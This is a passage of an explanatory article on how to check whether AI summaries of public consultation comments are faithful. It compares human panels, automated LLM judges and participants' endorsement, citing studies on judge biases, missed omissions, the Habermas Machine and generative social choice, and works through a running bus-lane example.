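The researchers also trained their own judge, DeliberationJudge, on 3,600 of the 4,500 sets of ratings and tested it on the other 900. It uses DeBERTa, a small model that processes text but doesn't generate it. Given the question, one opinion and the summary, DeliberationJudge produces a score for each criterion. It takes about 0.03 seconds per judgement, while most of the general models took more than eight. Checking a summary against 1,000 opinions one after another would therefore take about 30 seconds with DeliberationJudge and over two hours with most of the general models.

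*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* reports an overall correlation of about .48 between DeliberationJudge and people, although the four figures in the paper's table average .45. The table below also includes results for GPT-5 when given five example ratings, and for DeliberationJudge on two new questions, about phones in schools and flexible working.

| Criterion | What people rated | DeliberationJudge, original questions | GPT-5, original questions | DeliberationJudge, new questions |
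|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representativeness | How far the summary reflects their own view | .47 | .37 | .20 |
| Informativeness | How much useful information it gives | .44 | .13 | .05 |
| Neutrality | Whether it is balanced | .49 | .21 | .14 |
| Policy approval | Whether they would approve of policymakers using it | .38 | .27 | .23 |

The new questions had only about 200 raters in total, so the figures in the last column are rough, but the fall is too large to be noise. One likely cause is that the researchers split the original ratings at random into training and test sets. Six people had rated each summary, so nearly every summary in the test set had probably also appeared in the training data with other people's ratings. DeliberationJudge could have learned which summaries people tended to like. GPT-4.1, a larger model trained on the same ratings, also did much worse on the new questions.

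DeliberationJudge's training data wouldn't include a council's question about a bus lane either. The evidence that training produces a better judge covers only questions like those in the training data, so an evaluator with a new question would need to collect human ratings for it to check the judge's scores.

### What the human ratings measured

The 4,500 raters had not contributed to the summaries they rated. Suppose a model summarises ten comments that all concern bus times or cost, and a disabled resident who wrote none of them rates the result. She might give it a 1 for representativeness because it doesn't mention parking, even though it summarises the ten comments perfectly. Her rating depends on both the quality of the summary and whether the commenters shared her view.

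Each rating also came from one person. Six people rated every summary, but each compared it with their own opinion, so no two of them made the same judgement about representativeness. Without that repetition, it's hard to know how good a correlation of .47 is. If two people with the same opinion would give ratings that correlate at r, then a judge that captured everything they had in common could expect to reach this correlation with either of them:

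highest expected correlation = √r

If r were .25, the limit would be .50 and DeliberationJudge would be close to it, but if r were .64, the limit would be .80, leaving plenty of room for improvement. The researchers could estimate r by having two people rate the summary against the same written opinion. For neutrality and informativeness, they could already compare the six people's ratings of each summary.

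The finding that general models predict individual ratings poorly holds despite these objections, but it doesn't mean they judge summaries poorly. Some of the variation they failed to predict may come from differences in taste, or in how generously people use a five-point scale.

### Ranking 18 models

The researchers next used DeliberationJudge to compare 18 models as summarisers. Each model summarised between 10 and 300 opinions on each question, and DeliberationJudge scored every summary against each opinion that had gone into it. GPT-5 mini came first with an average of .622, just ahead of GPT-5 with .617. Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model, came last with .550. These scores are on a scale from 0 to 1, which relates to the raters' five-point scale as follows:

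score = (rating + 1) ÷ 8

The best and worst averages therefore correspond to ratings of about 4.0 and 3.4.

As with the average F1 score, a small difference in average rating can mean that a summary left out a view. Suppose a judge gave the short bus-lane summary a 5 for each of the 92 comments it reflects and a 1 for each of the eight about disabled parking. Its average rating would be 4.68, or .71 on DeliberationJudge's scale, while a summary that reflected every comment would score .75. Leaving out disabled parking would lower the score by only .04, about half the gap between the best and worst of the 18 models.

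To validate DeliberationJudge's ranking, the researchers compared it with people's ranking of the five models that had written the original summaries. The rank correlation was 1.00 for informativeness, .90 for both neutrality and policy approval, and .60 for representativeness. With only five models, a random ranking would produce a correlation of .60 or more about one time in six.

DeliberationJudge probably ranks Qwen3-0.6B below GPT-5 correctly, but its scores can't show that GPT-5 mini is better than GPT-5. The published margins of error, around ±.004, cover only the variation between samples, not any consistent errors by the judge.

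Average scores stopped rising once a model had about 100 opinions to summarise. The researchers see this as a weakness in the models. Other possible explanations are that the later opinions mostly repeated the earlier ones, or that DeliberationJudge can't detect further improvement.

### Two definitions of a minority

To test how well the models represented minorities, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on tariffs and another 1,000 on how AI had changed people's lives. They asked each person whether their opinion differed from that of most people in the US, and counted those who said yes as self-declared minorities. DeliberationJudge gave all the models lower representativeness scores for these people's opinions than for everyone else's. The gap was as large as .08 on tariffs, which is 0.64 points on the five-point scale, and about .02 on AI.

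The researchers also looked for statistically unusual opinions, whatever the writers thought of them. Software placed opinions with similar meanings close together in a mathematical space. The researchers grouped the tariff opinions by stance and the AI opinions by topic, then calculated a local outlier factor (LOF) for each opinion x within its group:

LOF(x) = average of D(y) over the 20 opinions y nearest to x ÷ D(x)

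D(x) = 1 ÷ average of max[d(x, y), r(y)] over the same 20 opinions

D measures how crowded the space around an opinion is. The distance between two opinions is d(x, y), and r(y) is the distance from y to its 20th-nearest neighbour. An LOF near 1 means x is in about as crowded a spot as its neighbours, and a higher value means it is more isolated. The researchers counted the 10% of opinions with the highest LOF in each group as the minority. DeliberationJudge's scores for these opinions averaged .03 lower on tariffs and .04 lower on AI.

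Fewer than 10% of the people who met at least one of the two definitions met both. If the published intersection rate is a share of all the opinions, about 18 people met both on tariffs, compared with about 12 expected by chance. One self-declared minority member was unsure about tariffs and wanted more data, a common position. One of the statistically unusual opinions was that tariffs help to restart conversations about race.

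Neither definition would reliably find the residents worried about disabled parking. Those residents might assume that most people agree with them. If 80 of 1,000 residents made the same objection in similar words, their comments would be close together, and none would have a high LOF. The council would do better to define its minorities with the codebook.

As a control, the researchers formed random groups of the same size as the statistically unusual minority. The gaps for these random groups were only .001 to .002, so group size doesn't explain the lower scores for minorities.

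But DeliberationJudge could have caused the gaps. It may give lower scores to hesitant or oddly worded opinions even when a summary includes them. A random group would not show the same gap, because it would contain no more of these opinions than usual. When the researchers repeated the test for statistically unusual opinions on all ten questions, every model had an average gap of between .031 and .040. They conclude that the problem is universal. But it would be surprising if models as different as Qwen3-0.6B and GPT-5 neglected minorities to almost the same degree, whereas a quirk of the judge would produce similar gaps for every model.

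An evaluator could test this by adding a sentence about tariffs and race to a summary and having the judge score that opinion again. If the score stayed low, the judge's scoring would be wrong. Asking the contributors would be more direct. Until someone runs one of these checks, the study gives good reason to suspect that AI summaries underrepresent minorities, but its figures don't show by how much.

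### Length, order and tone

Other research shows that judges respond to features of a text that have little to do with its quality. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models compare summaries of 200 science articles. The longer summary won 74% of the comparisons that produced a winner, although the winners were only about 13 or 14 words longer on average. Some of this preference may be justified, since a longer summary can include more. The fairer bus-lane summary, for example, is longer because it mentions parking. But after the researchers made the summaries almost equal in length, the longer one still won 57% of the time.

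*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a test of judges in several languages, gives more direct evidence of bias. When people rated two answers as equal and a judge did not, the judge picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time.

Newer judges seem to have the opposite problem. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026), the researchers padded the better of two answers with unnecessary words. All five of the 2026 models they tested, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, rejected that answer too often. Penalizing padding is reasonable, but a judge could mistake an extra sentence about eight residents for padding.

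The order in which a judge sees two summaries can also affect its verdict. Zarei and colleagues showed each pair in both orders, and one judge reversed its verdict on 53% of the pairs. *WARP*, the study of customer reviews, counted such reversals as ties, which left Claude Sonnet 4 with ties in 46% of its comparisons and DeepSeek v3.2 with ties in up to 71%. The models that Lukassen and colleagues tested were much less sensitive to order. Swapping the answers changed at most six more verdicts in 100 than repeating the question did, compared with 37 and 21 for two older judges. However, one answer in each pair was supposed to be clearly better. Two decent summaries of the same comments may be harder to tell apart, and order may then have more influence on the verdict.

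Repeating the same comparison won't expose position bias. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges and found that Gemini 2.5 Flash was highly consistent across runs but favoured one position by 12.5 percentage points.

Zarei and colleagues reduced the effect of order by letting judges declare a tie and having them write an analysis of each criterion first. Together, the changes cut disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65%. The judges then named the same winner in both orders in only 9% to 29% of cases, mostly because they declared so many ties. They remained least stable on informativeness, which is the criterion closest to coverage because it concerns which facts a summary keeps. The typical rate of disagreement was 43% for informativeness, compared with 4% for fluency.

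Lukassen and colleagues found that emotional language still sways new judges. They also tested cheaper models that return a probability for each verdict instead of a written explanation. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut a typical such model's accuracy from 99% to 42%, though it may also have made the answer less clear. A judge with this bias might prefer a summary that played down the distress of residents who need the disabled bays.

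### Favouring related models

A judge may also give higher scores to text from its own model or a related one. In *Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026), three recent models wrote 90 essays and reports and scored all of them out of ten. Popov estimated an expected score for each judge on its own company's texts, based on how strict the judge was and how the other judges rated those texts. GPT-6.1 Sol scored its own company's texts 0.34 points higher than expected, Gemini 4 Argon 0.55 higher, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 0.28 lower.

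All three judges scored the same text slightly lower, by .11 to .13 points on average, when its filename named an AI model instead of a person. An evaluator can avoid this by removing names before the judge sees a summary, but the writing style may still reveal where it came from.

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) studied four older families of open models. To avoid confusing favouritism with quality, they compared how different judges treated the same family's answers. Judges from that family supported its answers 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more than other judges did. These judges also found the wording of those answers more predictable. Adjusting for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%, so part of the preference may be for familiar wording.

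In *Play Favorites* (2025), GPT and Claude judges also gave higher scores to other models from their own families. The effects were small, but large enough to reverse a close ranking. If the council were choosing between summaries by Claude and Gemini, it should not use either company's model as the only judge. Statistical methods, such as one described by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), can estimate how much length or authorship shifts a judge's scores.

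### Political lean

A judge with a political lean could make a fair summary look slanted. *PoliticsBench* (2026) had three judges score one left-leaning text, one right-leaning text and one balanced text on a scale where positive numbers meant left. The averages were 50.1, −62.3 and 15.5. The judges distinguished the left-leaning text from the right-leaning one, but they placed the balanced text left of centre. With only one balanced text, we can't tell whether the judges leaned or the text did. As with a human panel, the evaluator also needs scores for texts that both sides accept as fair.

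The three judges' close agreement with each other doesn't show that they were right. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), three people and three models rated the political lean of 100 AI responses. The people's and models' average ratings correlated at .63, which is enough to show the general direction but not to decide individual cases.

In Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether models responded equally well to requests from opposing political sides. Its verdicts on even-handedness matched GPT-5's 92% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1's 94%. In a similar exercise, human raters agreed with each other 85% of the time. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of responses as even-handed when one of them was polite and neutral but hadn't done what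 the user asked, a weakness that would not show up in the agreement figures.

### Why judges pass omissions

Judges have the same trouble with summaries that read well but leave something out. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested this with AI notes of medical consultations. They made flawed copies of accurate notes, 293 with a fact missing and 202 with a fact added or changed. Judges scored each note against the transcript. A judge that couldn't tell the two apart would score the flawed copy lower about half the time, counting ties as half.

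| Type of error | How often eight versions of a judge scored the flawed copy lower |
|---|---|
| A fact added or changed | 79% to 94% |
| A fact missing | 50% to 63% |

An omission is harder for the judge to detect than an added fact because it leaves nothing in the note to compare with the transcript. Telling the judges to check for completeness made them flag more notes without making them much more accurate. Two versions flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with omissions, but also 32% of the accurate notes.

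Having the model list the facts in the transcript and look for each one in the note helped, but the judges still missed most of the notes with omissions. One version caught 25% of them and wrongly flagged 3% of the accurate notes, while another caught 37% and wrongly flagged 6%. Fox works for Composo, an AI evaluation company with an interest in better judges. The main tests used one family of models without extended reasoning, and newer models may do better. Two versions using a model from another family had the same weakness, though one was somewhat better at finding omissions.

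DeliberationJudge already does something similar, since it checks the summary against one opinion at a time. If the council ran it on a comment about disabled parking, it would check the summary for that specific point. This is an advantage over asking a model whether anything is missing, though DeliberationJudge's weak results on new questions limit its value.

Checking comments one by one doesn't help if the judge misunderstands the same comment as the summariser did. If the summariser takes the comment about the mother who can't walk far as a remark about distance, a judge with the same blind spot will too, and will find nothing missing from the summary. The chance of an omission getting through is:

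P(omission passes) = P(summariser misses the point) × P(judge misses it, given that the summariser did)

If the summariser and the judge each miss 30% of the points independently, 9% of the points will get past both. If they miss exactly the same points, all 30% will get past both. Testing the judge on a random sample of comments would show the same 30% error rate in both cases. To tell the cases apart, the evaluator has to test the judge on points that the summariser missed, which means having people read some of the comments and list the points before they see the summary or the judge's scores.

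## Participants' endorsement as the standard

An evaluator could show a summary to the people whose comments it summarises and ask them whether it is right. The resident who wrote that her mother can't walk far knows what she meant, so she could correct a summariser and an automated judge if both misread her comment.

In member checking, qualitative researchers take their categories, interpretations and conclusions back to the people who supplied the data. Those people can correct mistakes, dispute interpretations and add what they left out. In their textbook *Naturalistic Inquiry* (1985), Yvonna Lincoln and Egon Guba considered this the most important way to establish that findings are credible. They also warned that the check can mislead if the participants all share a myth or want to keep up a false appearance.

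Member checking has other problems. People may approve a report out of politeness, or because they assume the researcher knows better. Someone who has changed her mind since the interview may reject an accurate record of what she said. And when a finding combines many people's accounts, individual participants may have no reason to recognise themselves in it. For example, an analyst might conclude that residents on both sides of the bus-lane debate distrust the council. If every resident could veto that conclusion, the analyst could do little more than repeat their words.

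The last two objections matter less for a sentence like "Thirty-two people said that the lane would cost too much," which is a claim about what residents said. Each resident is the best authority on her own comment, but she has no special authority on what the other 99 said.

### Three questions that sound alike

A council that asks residents whether they "endorse" a summary could be asking any of three things:

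| Question | What a resident needs to know | Why she might say yes to a bad summary |
|---|---|---|
| Is my view in here? | What she meant | Her view is there, but someone else's is missing |
| Is the whole group fairly described? | What everyone wrote | She assumes that most people think as she does |
| Do I agree with this? | Her own opinion | The summary favours her side |

A resident who rejects the summary's conclusion can answer yes to the first two questions and no to the third. A bus-lane supporter who saw only the shorter summary might answer yes to all three, even though that summary leaves out eight people's objection.

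Some studies, such as *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, have raters score representativeness and policy approval separately. Others ask about only one, so an evaluator should check the question's wording before relying on an approval figure.

### The Habermas Machine

The best-known test of endorsement comes from Google DeepMind. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built a system called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It writes a "group statement" that the members of a small group should all be able to endorse. The process has five steps:

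1. About five people each write a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One language model drafts many possible group statements. Another predicts how each person would rank them, and a voting rule picks a winner from the predicted rankings.
3. The system repeats this to produce several statements. The participants rank them, and the same voting rule picks the group's favourite.
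4. Each person writes a critique of the favourite. The system uses the critiques to write revised statements, and the group ranks those too.
5. Each person chooses between the winning original and the winning revision.

To compare the system with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly made one member of each group the mediator. They trained the mediators and promised them a bonus for every statement the group preferred. The other members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the mediator's 44%. The mediators weren't professionals, and the comparison covered only first drafts, without critiques. The machine's statements were longer, about 126 words against 105. Length affected the ratings, but participants still endorsed the machine's statements more strongly after the researchers adjusted for it.

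The endorsement question was whether participants personally agreed with the statement. The researchers also asked 155 outsiders to rate the statements as summaries. The outsiders found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view. Their ratings showed no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. With 155 raters, the study could have missed a small difference, but the results suggest that a statement can win more support without being a fairer summary.

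Tessler and colleagues also estimated how much weight the statements gave to minority opinions. Software placed each opinion and each group statement on a scale from agreement to disagreement with the proposal. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and the first statements gave their opinions a weight of .29. After the critiques, the weight rose to .36, more than their share of the group, so the system was not just restating the majority's view.

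However, the line shows only which side an opinion is on. Residents worried about cost and residents worried about disabled parking would both be at the "disagree" end, so a statement could give opponents the right weight without mentioning parking.

The weights are also averages over many groups, as Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*. The system's voting rule can override a minority to satisfy a slight majority, so they propose a rule that gives every group a veto in proportion to its size. A group can block a statement if all its members prefer enough of the alternatives:

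share of possible statements that they all prefer > 1 − the group's share of the people

A group with 30% of the people can block a statement if its members all prefer more than 70% of the possible statements to it. The eight residents, who make up 8%, would have to prefer more than 92%. Suppose the model mentioned disabled parking in half of its drafts, and the eight preferred only those drafts to the short summary. They couldn't block it, because half is less than 92%. The veto would protect them from a summary that is unusually bad for them, but not from an omission the model often makes.

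The Habermas Machine also changed some participants' views. In about 30% of rounds, participants reported that their view had moved closer to the group's. In two-thirds of rounds, they chose the final group statement over their own original opinion as the best expression of their current view, though some may just have found it better written. Both results are desirable in a system meant to find common ground, but they make endorsement a weaker test of faithfulness. Someone who now agrees with a statement may endorse it even if it misreports what she first wrote. To check whether its summary is accurate, a council should therefore show residents their original comments next to it.

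### A final vote among peacebuilders

*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a process that used AI to draft statements but not to test them. Between April and July 2024, more than 100 civil-society peacebuilders took part in online dialogues. They were Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza.

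Participants wrote short responses and voted on some of each other's, and software estimated how they would have voted on the rest. Algorithms then picked responses likely to appeal to all three groups. Models from OpenAI's GPT-4 series condensed these into a few statements, which language experts and representatives of each side reviewed. Any of these steps could have introduced error or bias, so the participants then voted on every final statement, with no AI involved in the vote or the count.

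The researchers scored each statement by its agreement in the least favourable group:

score = lowest of the three groups' agreement rates

This gives each group equal influence, however many of its members take part. All five demands addressed to world leaders scored at least 90%, and participants ranked "an immediate ceasefire and release of all hostages" first. Five messages to people in the region scored from 84%, for demanding an end to occupation and settlement expansion, to 96%, for recognising both peoples' right to self-determination.

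These figures are impressive for the first months after October 2023, and the final vote makes it hard to dismiss the statements as the model's invention. But the vote didn't test whether the statements covered everything participants cared about. A participant could agree with all five demands even if the one she cared about most had been left out. By design, the process dropped responses that divided the groups, so the statements were not meant to summarise everything people had said.

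Konya and colleagues acknowledge that methods based on agreement may favour "anodyne" statements over specific ones. They also warn that the participants had chosen to take part and were all peacebuilders, so the results don't describe Israelis and Palestinians in general. For future projects, they suggest holding the final vote among a more representative group, using telephone interviews and in-person sampling.

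### Generative social choice

Instead of searching for one statement that everyone can accept, an AI system can write several, each for a different part of the group. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, combine this idea with voting theory. To represent n people with k statements, their method works as follows:

1. Look for a statement that some group of n/k people would all rate highly, making the lowest rating in the group as high as possible.
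2. Add the statement to the list, and set aside the n/k people who rate it highest.
3. Repeat with the remaining people until the list has k statements.

If the system can predict everyone's ratings perfectly, the list is certain to meet a stricter version of justified representation, the guarantee for sizeable groups that De and colleagues used in their audit. The stricter version matches every statement with an equal number of people. The list fails if there is a group S, an omitted statement a and a rating t for which all of these hold:

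size of S ≥ n/k

uᵢ(a) ≥ t for every person i in S

uᵢ(mᵢ) < t for every person i in S

Here uᵢ is person i's rating of a statement, and mᵢ is the statement matched with that person. Everyone in a group large enough to deserve a statement would give the omitted statement at least a certain rating, and none of them would rate the statement matched with them that highly.

The ordinary guarantee allowed a bus-lane report with one sentence on faster buses and nine on cost. The stricter version, which requires equal matching, rules out that report because only ten people can be matched with the sentence on buses. The other 50 supporters would be matched with sentences about cost, and they would have a clear complaint.

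In practice, the system has to guess the ratings. GPT-4o's guesses were off by an average of 0.93 points on a scale from 0 to 6. A sequel, also called *Generative Social Choice* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025), proves a weaker guarantee that allows for such errors. As the guesses get worse, a group has to be larger or have a stronger complaint for the guarantee to protect it.

Fish and colleagues tried the method on abortion policy in August 2024. They collected the views of 100 US residents, produced five statements and asked another 100 people how well each one captured their viewpoint. They then matched each statement with 20 of these people, in the arrangement that gave the highest average rating. Of this second group, 84 had said that their matched statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally".

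The 84% figure covers only people's ratings of the statement matched to them, so someone could give that statement full marks and still think the other four misrepresented the country. The raters also hadn't contributed any of the original opinions, so their answers show that the list suited people similar to the contributors, not that it preserved what the contributors had written. When the researchers asked GPT-4o for five statements in a single prompt, 78 people gave their matched statement one of the top two ratings, six in 100 fewer than with the more elaborate method.

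Neither the ordinary guarantee nor the stricter one protects groups smaller than n/k, which was 20 in the abortion study. Five people in that study gave the top rating to an omitted statement that favoured criminalising abortion in all cases, and a lower rating to the statement matched with them, but they were too few to be protected.

### When simulated people give the approval

Asking real people takes time, so several projects from 2026 use AI simulations of them instead. In *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation*, Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues (2026) study a system that would consult simulated members of the public before answering a contentious question. For example, it might hold simulations of 1,000 people and consult ten for each question. They prove that a small, well-chosen set can approximately represent a much larger population, as long as the simulations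 are close to the people they stand for.

Kraiczy and colleagues didn't test that condition in their experiments. They had no ratings from real people, so they measured how well the ten chosen simulations represented the other simulations. The ten could represent the 1,000 perfectly even if all 1,000 misrepresented the public.

There is some evidence that simulated people are too easy to please. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) ran 1,000 discussions in which AI agents represented simulated people and drafted rules for groups of cooperating AI systems. Every discussion ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed, and the simulated people were easily satisfied with the rules. To produce lasting disagreement, the researchers had to give the agents a fixed budget to divide, so that more money for one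 priority meant less for another.

They then recruited 746 real people to try three ways of dividing a budget. Participants' average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 when they joined the discussion themselves, 6.9 when an AI agent spoke for them and 6.1 when a single AI system interviewed them and decided alone. The other members of the discussion were AI agents in every case, so the study can't show how these methods compare with a discussion among people. But participants noticed a difference between speaking and having an agent speak for them, even though they generally agreed that the agent had represented their opinions accurately.

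Simulations may also miss the people whose answers matter most when checking a summary for missing views. In *Assessing the Human-Likeness of LLM-Driven Digital Twins* (2025), simulated respondents gave answers closer to the middle of the scale than real people did, and on some questions they showed much less distrust of the health care system. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) cites earlier studies in which simulated averages resembled human averages but patterns within subgroups differed. A simulated check of the bus-lane summary could therefore estimate overall approval correctly but miss the eight residents who would reject it.

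Habermolt is a public website where an AI agent can join discussions on a user's behalf, using what it remembers about that user. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) found in *Habermolt* that opinions the agents wrote from memory were more alike (average similarity .745, where 1 means identical) than those they wrote after interviewing the user about the topic (.649). In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same four words. Only 33 of the opinions came from interviews, and the users who completed one may have been unusual. Still, the comparison suggests that some agents were giving the model's usual answer instead of their user's.

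### A summary with 92% approval

Real people's approval can be misleading too. Suppose the council sends the short bus-lane summary to all 100 residents and asks, "Is your view in here?" Everyone replies honestly:

| Residents | Number | Said yes | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 92 | 92% |
| Supporters | 60 | 60 | 100% |
| Opponents | 40 | 32 | 80% |
| Opponents worried about cost | 32 | 32 | 100% |
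| Opponents worried about disabled parking | 8 | 0 | 0% |

The council could truthfully announce that 92% of residents found their view in the summary. If it instead reported the lowest approval on either side, as the peacebuilders' project did with its three groups, the figure would be 80%, which still sounds good. The council finds a group that unanimously rejected the summary only when it divides the opponents by their reasons.

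Asking residents whether the summary was fair to everyone wouldn't solve the problem. The other 92 haven't read the eight comments about disabled parking, so most of them would have no reason to call the summary unfair.

In practice, many residents wouldn't reply, and the result would depend on who did. Suppose half of the supporters and half of the people worried about cost reply, but only two of the eight worried about parking do. Approval would be 46 out of 48, or 96%. If all eight were angry enough to reply and only a quarter of the others did, approval of the same summary would be 23 out of 31, or 74%. To avoid overstating the first result, the council could report that 46 of the 100 residents approved, two did not and 52 didn't answer. Approval among all 100 could be anywhere from 46% to 98%.

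The council could also get a high score by saying very little. Consider this summary:

> Residents care about their street and want it to work for everyone. They hope the council will weigh the benefits of a bus lane against its drawbacks.

All 100 residents might agree with this, and it is flattering to them, but the council can't learn from it how many people support the lane or why anyone opposes it. To avoid this problem, Fish and colleagues require each statement to express a complete viewpoint. They expected that if each statement could cover a separate aspect of people's views, the result would be a list of vague, inoffensive statements.

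Low and colleagues looked for the same problem on Habermolt by comparing ten ways of producing a group statement. Two AI judges scored how specific each statement was and whether it represented the agents' views better than a standard summary. The website's own method scored highest on representation but produced fairly general statements. Prompting a model to be specific gave the most practical statements, but the researchers conclude that agents didn't recognise these as their own.

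That conclusion depends heavily on which model is the judge. GPT-5.4 mini favoured the specific statement over the standard summary in 26% of the comparisons where it gave a consistent verdict, while Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured it in 87%. The study covered only ten discussions, and no users rated the statements. Specific statements plausibly lose support, but these results don't show how much.

People may also feel better about a process for reasons unrelated to the accuracy of a summary. *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) tested an AI tool that summarises what speakers said at council meetings and links to their comments. After using the tool, 46% of the 72 participants agreed that their own voice was heard in local government, up from 28% before. They didn't become more likely to believe that public comments influence the council. The tool may well have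 shown them speakers who shared their concerns, which is useful, but feeling heard is not evidence that the summaries were complete.

### Asking what is missing

Most of these weaknesses have at least a partial remedy. The council can report approval separately for each view in its codebook, including the rare ones, along with how many people in each group replied. For a group as small as eight, it should give the counts as well as the percentage, since one reply can change the percentage a lot.

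It should also ask an open question, such as "What did you say that is missing or wrong?" An approval rate barely changes when a few people object, but one clear answer to this question can reveal a missing view. If each of the eight residents has a 25% chance of replying, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one does is:

1 − .75⁸ = .90

The council would therefore have a 90% chance of learning about disabled parking, provided anyone who replied mentioned it and someone read the answer. A view held by only one resident would still have a 75% chance of going unreported.

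To check whether residents are approving a summary because it is vague, the council could show some of them a summary of comments about a bus lane in another town. If they find their view in that summary almost as often as in the real one, their approval of the real one is weak evidence that it represents them.

Residents should then be able to see a corrected version. Experiments with the Habermas Machine provide good evidence that corrections help. In the three main experiments, participants preferred the revised statement to the original 64% to 68% of the time. They might have preferred it only because they had put work into the critiques, so Tessler and colleagues ran another experiment in which everyone wrote critiques but the system used them for only some of the statements. Participants ranked the statements that used the critiques higher.

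But a correction button is not enough. Of the 91 Habermolt users whose agents had submitted an opinion through the website's own system, only eight had ever revised one, even though the website emailed users every week asking them to review what their agents had done. If the council counted every resident who didn't complain as satisfied, it would include many who had never looked at the summary. It would learn more by contacting a random sample of contributors directly and trying harder to reach people whose comments match nothing in the summary.

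A contributor can check a summary more easily if she can see what happened to her own comment. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) finds that critics of AI mediation repeatedly argue that endorsement is not enough, and that people must also be able to trace and contest how a system represents them. In the bus lane example, each resident could receive her comment next to the sentence meant to cover it. Residents who wrote about disabled parking would find either no sentence or one about cost.

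Fish and colleagues suggest a further check for important decisions. Participants would vote on each other's statements as well as the AI system's list, and the organiser would adopt the list only if no participant's statement gave a large enough group grounds for complaint. The check uses real votes instead of predicted ones. To protect the residents who need disabled parking, the council would have to set the minimum group size at eight or lower.

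But the council shouldn't accept every correction automatically. Low and colleagues note that a user who edits an opinion may be fixing the agent's mistake or may have changed her mind, and they recommend asking which. A resident might also want the summary to say that "many" people fear losing the disabled bays, when only eight mentioned them. The council can restore her objection and still report the number as eight. If she has thought of a new argument since the consultation closed, the council can record it separately as a late comment.

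## Combining the three standards in one evaluation

Human panels, automated judges and participants can each answer questions that the others can't, so a thorough evaluation uses all three.

| | Human panel | Automated judge | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the summary make unsupported claims? | Yes | Yes, especially for definite errors | Only about their own comments |
| Does it omit a view? | Yes, if members read the comments first | Often not, unless it checks each comment separately | Yes, if the people who hold the view reply |
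| Does it report how common each view is? | Yes, by coding all the comments or a random sample | Yes, after correction against human codes | No, since they haven't read the other comments |
| Is the tone fair? | Yes, if both sides are on the panel | Partly, because style can sway it | Yes, for their own comments |
| Do the people it describes accept it? | No | No | Yes |
| Main cost | Hours of reading | Human labels to check it against | Contacting people and following up |
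| Main weakness | Anchoring on the tool's labels | Sharing the summariser's blind spots | Silence, or approval of something vague |

### What to infer when they disagree

Averaging the three verdicts would hide the individual results. Suppose the judge passes the short bus-lane summary, but a panel member points out that it omits disabled parking, which eight comments mention. Anyone can confirm this by reading the comments, so the judge's verdict shouldn't count against the panel member's point. The council should restore the parking objection to the summary, then have people recheck other summaries that the judge passed.

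The judge may also find something the panel missed. If it reports that a comment matches nothing in the summary, someone should read that comment before dismissing the report as a false alarm.

If the panel approves a summary and residents reject it, the council needs to know whether the residents were judging how the summary treated their own comments or how it described the comments overall. A resident who says that the summary misread her own comment is probably right. If she objects that the summary makes the lane sound popular, the council can check the count. If 60 of the 100 comments support the lane, the summary is accurate on that point. When residents approve a summary but the panel finds an omission, the residents' approval doesn't invalidate the panel's finding.

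Even if all three standards agree, something may be missing, because the coders and the judge can overlook the same thing and the comment's writer might not reply.

Two human panels can also disagree with each other. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) used 1,600 summaries of news articles that three experts and five online workers had rated separately. One judge's scores correlated at about .55 with the experts' ratings and .04 with the online workers'. Each online worker's ratings correlated at about .62 with the average of the others', so the workers weren't answering at random. But their ratings depended partly on the article and hardly at all on which of 16 systems had summarised it, so they couldn't show which system was best.

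Narayanan doesn't identify the cause, and the result comes from one dataset. Still, a council that reports agreement "with people" should say which people and check, for example with planted omissions, that those people's ratings distinguish good summaries from bad ones.

Separating the summaries that the panel agrees about from those that divide it helps in interpreting a judge's disagreements. A judge that disagrees with a united panel is probably wrong, but when the panel is divided, it may simply be taking one side. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026), a study of judges that rated summaries of computer code, GPT-4 Turbo matched people less well than people matched each other, even on the items people agreed about most.

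### Correcting a judge's count

Suppose an evaluator tests the council's tool on 1,000 sets of comments, and a judge flags 20% of the summaries as omitting a minority view. Some of those flags will be false alarms, and the judge will have missed some real omissions. People can measure both kinds of error by checking a sample. Sensitivity is the share of summaries with an omission that the judge flags, and specificity is the share without one that it correctly leaves alone. If sensitivity is .70 and specificity is .90, the true rate is:

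true rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

true rate = (.20 + .90 − 1) ÷ (.70 + .90 − 1) = .167

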